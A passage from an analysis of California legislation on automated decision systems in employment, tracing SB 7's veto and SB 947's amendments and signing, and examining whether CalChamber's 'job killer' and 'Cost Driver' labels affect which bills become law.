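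CalChamber's coalition predicted that SB 947 would have a "chilling effect" and make it harder to develop tools that reduce bias. McNerney and the unions replied that their bills let employers use an ADS as long as a person stayed involved. That is true of the rules on dismissal, but each bill, in at least one version, also banned particular uses, and CalChamber's examples against those bans were more convincing. Banks use predictive software to detect fraud, which can expose dishonest employees as well as customers. Customer ratings may be the best evidence of how someone works when no supervisor is present. The Assembly removed the ban on prediction from SB 7 but kept a rule against using customer ratings as the only or main data for an employment decision.

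The Assembly privacy committee argued that some of the tools are not useful. One company's cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers their bonuses. A journalist got high scores from a hiring tool while reading aloud from an irrelevant German Wikipedia entry. Little would be lost if new duties led employers to drop tools like these.

Neither side offered evidence on how many employers would stop using their software. The unions cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. If the survey is right, most managers who used AI were already involved in the decisions, so a duty to review them would have given them little reason to stop using it.

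### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He said the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even "the most innocuous tools". He also said its restrictions were too broad. For example, it restricted the use of customer ratings, which he thought could help employers reward good workers. Finally, he said the privacy agency's rules would partly cover discipline and dismissal, and he wanted to see how well they worked before adding new law.

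All three match arguments that CalChamber or its allies had made, but Newsom left out several others. The reprinted passages don't mention lawsuits, penalties, small businesses or the cost to consumers, although cost was the reason for CalChamber's label.

Newsom also wrote that unregulated use of automated decision systems could in certain cases harm workers, and that he shared McNerney's concern about discipline, dismissal and deactivation. He did not criticize the ban on relying solely on software for those decisions. A narrower bill on dismissal would have avoided his first two objections and left only the question of whether to wait.

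CalChamber thanked the governor for hearing "the concerns of a broad, diverse coalition" and said business leaders were ready to work on a more targeted approach. Others had also asked for the veto, including Senator Steven Choi (2025), who complained in *Veto Request* that SB 7 targeted businesses "of all sizes, across every industry". CalChamber's coalition used the same phrase against SB 947.

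### How SB 947 changed

As introduced, SB 947 did not require notice before an automated decision system was used or notice to applicants, which removed Newsom's first objection. In other respects it went further than the bill he had vetoed. The version the Senate labor committee considered in April 2026 required an "independent investigation" whenever a system merely assisted in a decision to discipline or dismiss someone. It restored the private right of action and the ban on predicting workers' behavior, and it kept the rule on customer ratings that Newsom had singled out.

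The bill also restricted the use of personal data to set pay. McNerney gave the example of ShiftKey, an app for nurses. He said it could use a nurse's record of accepting or ignoring shifts to offer her the lowest wage she was likely to take.

CalChamber's coalition called McNerney's bill a step backward because it undid many of the amendments to SB 7. The complaint was accurate at the time. The coalition pointed out that an employer would need to conduct a full investigation regardless of whether the software had contributed 1% or 99% to the decision. By June, the bill no longer included the private right of action or the rule on customer ratings, and it required an investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the software. The Assembly privacy committee called the bill "significantly narrower" than SB 7, but still printed the coalition's complaint that it was a step backward.

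The amendments of 21 August went much further. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that "worker" became "employee", which excluded independent contractors, and that the rules no longer covered deactivation. Employers would now have to give a dismissed employee a description, rather than a copy, of the data behind the decision. CalChamber withdrew its Cost Driver label because of these amendments. The Assembly then passed the bill 53–14, compared with 45–17 for SB 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 31 August.

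GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. It differs from the final version of SB 7 as follows:

| Provision | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days ahead, or by 1 April 2026 for systems already in use | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | None |
| List of systems in use | Required | None |
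| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main data | No rule |
| Sole reliance on an ADS | Banned for discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Banned for discipline and dismissal |
| Human review, if the employer relies primarily on an ADS | Review the output and compile other relevant information, if any | Corroborate the decision, or don't use the output |
| Notice after the decision | Required if the employer relied primarily on an ADS | Same, and it must say that a person corroborated the output |
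| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months, once a year | Description of the data, on request |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once use of an ADS is shown |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Same |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

CalChamber describes the final bill as applying only to discipline and dismissal. That is nearly right, but the bill also bans employers from using an ADS to break employment law, infer protected characteristics such as race or religion, or predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. These bans apply to every kind of decision.

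SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 about dismissal itself, because an employer who can't corroborate the software's output may not use it. But SB 947 defines corroboration, which AB 1651 had left undefined in 2022, broadly enough that the reviewer may rely on the same data the software used. If the call center's software had miscounted an agent's calls, a reviewer who looked only at the software's records might confirm the mistake.

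The loss of the earlier notices could also make the law hard to use. An employer sends a notice only if it decides that it relied primarily on the software, so an employee whose score was called a secondary factor may never learn that there was a score to challenge. The burden of proof helps employees only after someone has brought a case and shown that the employer used an ADS.

The final law excludes contractors, so it doesn't cover some of the unions' best examples. In April the unions had described Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors who can lose their work through an app after late deliveries, even when a traffic jam or a locked gate caused the delay. Uber and Lyft had objected that rules for such drivers would conflict with Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based work, and with a 2025 law that lets drivers bargain over deactivation. The Senate committee's staff had asked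 McNerney to consider the conflict with the 2025 law. Leaving the drivers out avoids both conflicts.

By August, McNerney had accepted most of what the coalition had asked for in April. The final bill had no private right of action, no general ban on prediction, no duties toward contractors and no requirement to provide raw data or confidential evidence. CalChamber still opposed it. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that CalChamber cited compliance costs and potential penalties, objections that lawmakers could fully answer only by removing the bill's duties.

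Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, along with three other bills on AI in the workplace. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, but section 1526.7 of SB 947 delays the duties it imposes until 1 July 2027.

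## Do the labels change what happens to a bill?

Few labeled bills become law in the form that drew the label, and no labeled AI bill has. The labels may work, or CalChamber may pick bills that would have failed or changed anyway. Bills that CalChamber opposed without a label did about as badly, so the label probably adds little.

### The 93% success rate

When CalChamber retired the "job killer" name, it credited the list with a success rate of more than 93%. By its own yearly tally, CalChamber named 861 job killers from 1997 to 2024, and 92.7% of them did not become law. Governors signed 63 and vetoed 112. The other 686, or 80% of the total, never reached a governor.

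The totals vary slightly between sources. *A Brief Analysis of the Cal Chamber's 'Job Killer' Bill Program* (Micheli, 2022) matches the tally through 2022, with 824 bills named, 167 sent to governors and 58 signed. Dan Walters's CalMatters column, *Has California's much-dreaded 'job killer' list lost some of its bite?*, gives 157 sent and 59 signed. Either way, about 93% of the named bills were not signed.

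The next table breaks the tally down by governor. The last column is calculated from the yearly figures in Micheli's *California Bills* (2025).

| Governor | Job killers named | Reached the governor | Signed | Vetoed | Veto rate for job killers | Veto rate for all bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (Republican), 1997–98 | 121 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 21% |
| Davis (Democrat), 1999–2003 | 130 | 44 | 32 | 12 | 27% | 18% |
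| Schwarzenegger (Republican), 2004–10 | 253 | 69 | 6 | 63 | 91% | 26% |
| Brown (Democrat), 2011–18 | 226 | 26 | 15 | 11 | 42% | 14% |
| Newsom (Democrat), 2019–24 | 131 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 38% | 14% |

All five governors vetoed job killers more often than other bills, but the two Republicans vetoed 83 of 89 and the three Democrats vetoed 29 of 86. The label was the same for all five, so most of this gap presumably comes from the governors' own views on business regulation. Davis, for example, signed the bill creating the country's first comprehensive paid family leave program in 2002, although CalChamber had listed it as a job killer. CalChamber's president called the bill "one of the worst" the group had opposed, according to Capital & Main's *California Expose*.

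Since 2011, with Democrats as governors, CalChamber's success rate has depended mostly on the Legislature. Only 42 of the 357 bills it labeled job killers from 2011 to 2024 reached a governor.

Walters argued in 2023 that the list was losing influence. Seven job killer bills reached Newsom that year, compared with eight in the previous four years. Walters attributed this partly to labor unrest and partly to Lorena Gonzalez, who had won passage of some labeled bills as a legislator and now led the state's labor federation. He expected Newsom to sign most of the seven. Newsom signed four and vetoed three. By CalChamber's count, only one job killer bill reached him in 2024, so the 2023 increase did not continue.

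### Bills that become law without their label

CalChamber's count leaves out bills that became law after losing the label. Its 2024 tally lists one job killer as sent to Newsom and signed, SB 399, which covers what employers may say to workers about politics, religion and unions. But Newsom also signed AB 2499, which expanded leave related to crimes. CalChamber had labeled it a job killer but removed the label after amendments exempted employers with fewer than 25 employees and shortened some of the leave.

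CalChamber still includes AB 2499 in the 18 job killers it says it identified in 2024, but doesn't count it among those signed, which raises the success rate. Counting it would raise the number signed that year from one to two. The tally doesn't list such cases for earlier years, so we can't correct the 93% figure from the tally alone.

AB 701, the warehouse bill of 2021, and four of the AI bills also became law after losing their labels:

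- **AB 701 (2021).** Amendments limited lawsuits under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf, to enforcement of the quota rules. They also made clear that employers didn't have to collect data on work speed. CalChamber removed the label but stayed opposed, partly because the bill called for a safety regulation that it thought would overlap with an existing one.
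- **AB 325 (2025).** CalChamber attributes the removal only to "amendments" to this bill on shared pricing algorithms. It still opposed the version Newsom signed.
- **AB 1979 (2026).** Amendments on 2 July removed oversight duties that CalChamber considered burdensome for health facilities, and replaced the rules on liability with ones it found more reasonable. CalChamber became neutral.
- **SB 951 (2026).** Amendments on 21 August narrowed the layoff notices. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes the final law as giving workers more information on layoffs caused by AI and ordering a state study of AI's impact on hiring. CalChamber stayed opposed.
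- **AB 1331 (2026).** This bill shrank the most. In September 2025 it covered all off-duty areas, but after the amendments of 21 August 2026 it covered only bathrooms. CalChamber removed the label but still opposed the bill.

Not all five laws were defeats for CalChamber, because narrowing a bill is also a success for a lobbyist. AB 701 still regulated warehouse quotas, but little was left of AB 1331. A local business group's summary of CalChamber's results, published by the Torrance Chamber, fairly describes AB 1979 as one of the Cost Drivers that "failed to advance in their original form".

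CalChamber wrote on its agenda page that "all but one" of the 2025 Cost Drivers "failed to move forward", but the same page shows that five of the 29 bills became law after losing the label. CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that only SB 7 passed the Legislature "with its most problematic provisions intact". This is easier to defend, though CalChamber decides which provisions were the most problematic.

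A yearly count can also include delayed bills as defeats. AB 1331 was among the bills that "failed to move forward" in 2025, but it became law a year later.

### The 19 AI bills

Newsom signed none of the 19 labeled AI bills while the label was still attached. The results were:

- Five became law after amendments and tag removal (AB 325, AB 1331, AB 1979, SB 947 and SB 951).
- One, SB 259, became law on a different subject.
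- Newsom vetoed two, SB 7 and AB 2575.
- Eleven died or, in the case of AB 2564, apparently died.

CalChamber's way of counting gives it a perfect record on these bills. But if any law on a bill's original subject counts as a loss for CalChamber, it lost on five of the 19, or 26%. Adding AB 701 would make that six of 20.

Removing the label didn't guarantee that a bill would pass. AB 446, on discounts based on personal data, lost its label in 2025 after amendments limited it to grocery stores and deleted the right to sue, but it still stalled in the Senate. Outside AI, the label doesn't always stop a bill. In 2026 Newsom signed AB 2646, on farmworkers' wages, and CalChamber's final list doesn't record its label being removed.

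Labeled AI bills got further in 2026 than in 2025. Of the nine that CalChamber labeled in 2025, two reached Newsom that year, and he signed one. The 2026 list had 12 bills, four left over from 2025 and eight new. Six reached Newsom, who signed five, including SB 259.

The legislative calendar may explain part of this. Authors could postpone a bill in 2025 and try again the next year, but a bill that didn't pass in 2026 would die, so they had a strong reason to accept amendments. SB 947, SB 951 and AB 1331 all got their decisive amendments on 21 August, ten days before the deadline. The state's labor federation sponsored or co-sponsored all three, so the parties may have settled them together.

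### Do labeled bills do worse than other bills?

According to Micheli's figures, about 37% of the bills introduced from 1997 to 2024 became law, compared with 7% of job killers. The comparison isn't very useful for judging the label's effect. Many ordinary bills have no organized opponents, and a bill opposed by the state's main business lobby would probably do worse than those even without a label.

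A better comparison is with bills that CalChamber opposed but did not label. The air quality, climate change, crime, education, elections and energy sections of its status report (CalChamber, 2025) list 15 such bills. Two became law, Newsom vetoed two, and the other 11 failed or stalled. The share that became law, 13%, was slightly lower than the 17% of that year's Cost Drivers (five of 29) that became law after losing their labels. In this small comparison, labeled bills were no less likely to become law, though none of the 15 unlabeled bills is about AI.

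The AI bills are harder to compare because no full list exists of the ones CalChamber opposed without a label. Of the ten such bills discussed earlier, Newsom signed four (SB 53, SB 243, AB 1609 and AB 1883) and vetoed two (SB 1047 and AB 1064). The others apparently failed. That means 40% became law, compared with 26% of the labeled ones. The gap is consistent with the label having a modest effect, but one or two different outcomes would close most of it. The ten also include several well-known bills, which probably had unusually strong support.

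Two legislators each wrote both a labeled and an unlabeled bill. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's unlabeled AB 2930 stalled on the Senate floor at the end of the 2024 session, and her labeled AB 1018 failed at the same stage two years later. Assemblymember Bryan's AB 1221, on workplace surveillance, was labeled in 2025 and died in Appropriations, while his unlabeled AB 1883 became law in 2026. The second pair suggests the label may have had an effect, but the signed version of AB 1883 was mainly about inferring workers' emotions and collecting data from their brains, and by then unions were pressing Newsom hard to sign AI bills.

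No published study appears to have isolated the effect of either label. All of this evidence is descriptive, and two main problems make it hard to draw causal conclusions from it.

The labels' effect is hard to measure because CalChamber chooses which bills to label. It may choose some that have almost no chance. CalChamber wrote in its entry for SB 632 of 2025, on hospital workers' injuries, that the idea "has been tried nine times before and failed every time", so the label probably had little to do with the bill missing its deadline in July. But CalChamber may also label the bills it fears most, which may have powerful sponsors. A low success rate for those bills would be stronger evidence that the labels have an effect.

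CalChamber also decides when to add and remove labels. Five of the six AI bills that lost their labels became law, but none of the other 13 became law on its original subject. This doesn't show that removing the label got the five bills passed, because their authors had already agreed to the amendments that led to the removal. They may have agreed because the bills were close to passing and needed votes.

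The labels' effect is also hard to isolate because CalChamber lobbies against the bills it labels. KQED reported in 2019 that CalChamber had spent nearly $720,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of that year, which made it one of the biggest spenders in Sacramento. That sum covered all its lobbying, not only its work against job killers. CalChamber's president at the time, Allan Zaremberg, attributed the list's success to "good lobbying and their bad ideas", without mentioning the label.

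CalChamber can also drop a label without reducing the rest of its campaign. Its floor alert calling AB 701 a job killer listed 18 other groups, and the letter it sent in August 2021, after removing the label, listed 24. An author facing a coalition of that size would still have had good reason to negotiate.

The label itself could still plausibly matter. *'Job killers' that aren't*, an op-ed in the Los Angeles Times (2011), argued that business groups repeat the phrase in the hope that it will become "each bill's default sound bite". According to the excerpt in SEJ's *'Job Killers That Aren't'*, many politicians avoid labeled bills because they don't want to be known for killing jobs, and Schwarzenegger used the list to guide his vetoes. But Schwarzenegger also vetoed unlabeled bills at the highest rate of the five governors and may have disliked most of the labeled ones anyway. Both CalChamber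 and its critics have reasons to exaggerate the label's power, since CalChamber wants to impress its members and its critics want to show that business has too much influence.

The label may be most useful in negotiations. CalChamber can offer to remove it if a bill's author accepts amendments, and by removing it CalChamber publicly signals to legislators that the bill is less objectionable than before. Even if this works, the effect of removing the label would be hard to separate from the effect of CalChamber softening its opposition.

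### Other reasons AI bills failed or passed

The cost to the state may have stopped some of the bills. Of the 11 that died, four died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee (AB 1221, SB 384, AB 1898 and AB 2027). But cost alone probably wasn't decisive, because SB 7 and SB 947 both got through Appropriations even though analysts thought each could cost the state millions of dollars a year.

Technology companies also lobbied against many AI bills, including some that CalChamber never labeled. Legislators and labor advocates told Merchant that they had never seen a campaign quite like the industry's. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that backed the unions' bills, described "millions of dollars" going through a campaign by "the Chamber of Commerce, the tech industry, and their allies". She did not say how much of that CalChamber spent or which bills the money affected.

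Unions put much more pressure on Newsom in 2026 than a reader would guess from CalChamber's lists. At an event in February, after he had vetoed SB 7, labor leaders from Nevada and other states that vote early in the Democratic primaries told him to get tougher on AI if he wanted their support for a presidential run in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* reported that Gonzalez said at the event that the state federation would sponsor or support two dozen bills that year. Union leaders there also argued that the public broadly supports regulating AI. In a Gallup poll released in September 2025, 80% of Americans wanted regulation to protect them from AI even if it slowed innovation.

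Nine of the unions' AI bills reached Newsom. In September, the president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, wrote to him that the nine were "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI" (Lost Coast Outpost, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded*, 2026). Newsom signed seven, including the four that had lost their Cost Driver labels that summer. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, suggested that this might help him in his expected presidential campaign.

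Union pressure probably helped, but it can't explain everything. The Legislature had narrowed the bills before they reached Newsom, and SB 947 already met most of the objections in his veto of SB 7. He was also willing to disappoint unions. *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026) reported that he angered some of them that same month by vetoing bills on pensions and working from home. Perhaps union pressure made Newsom want to sign something on AI at work, while business opposition limited how much the bills would do.

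The two union-backed AI bills that Newsom vetoed were about health care. AB 2575, which would have protected health workers who refused to follow an AI recommendation, still had its Cost Driver label. SB 903, which would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, wasn't on CalChamber's list.
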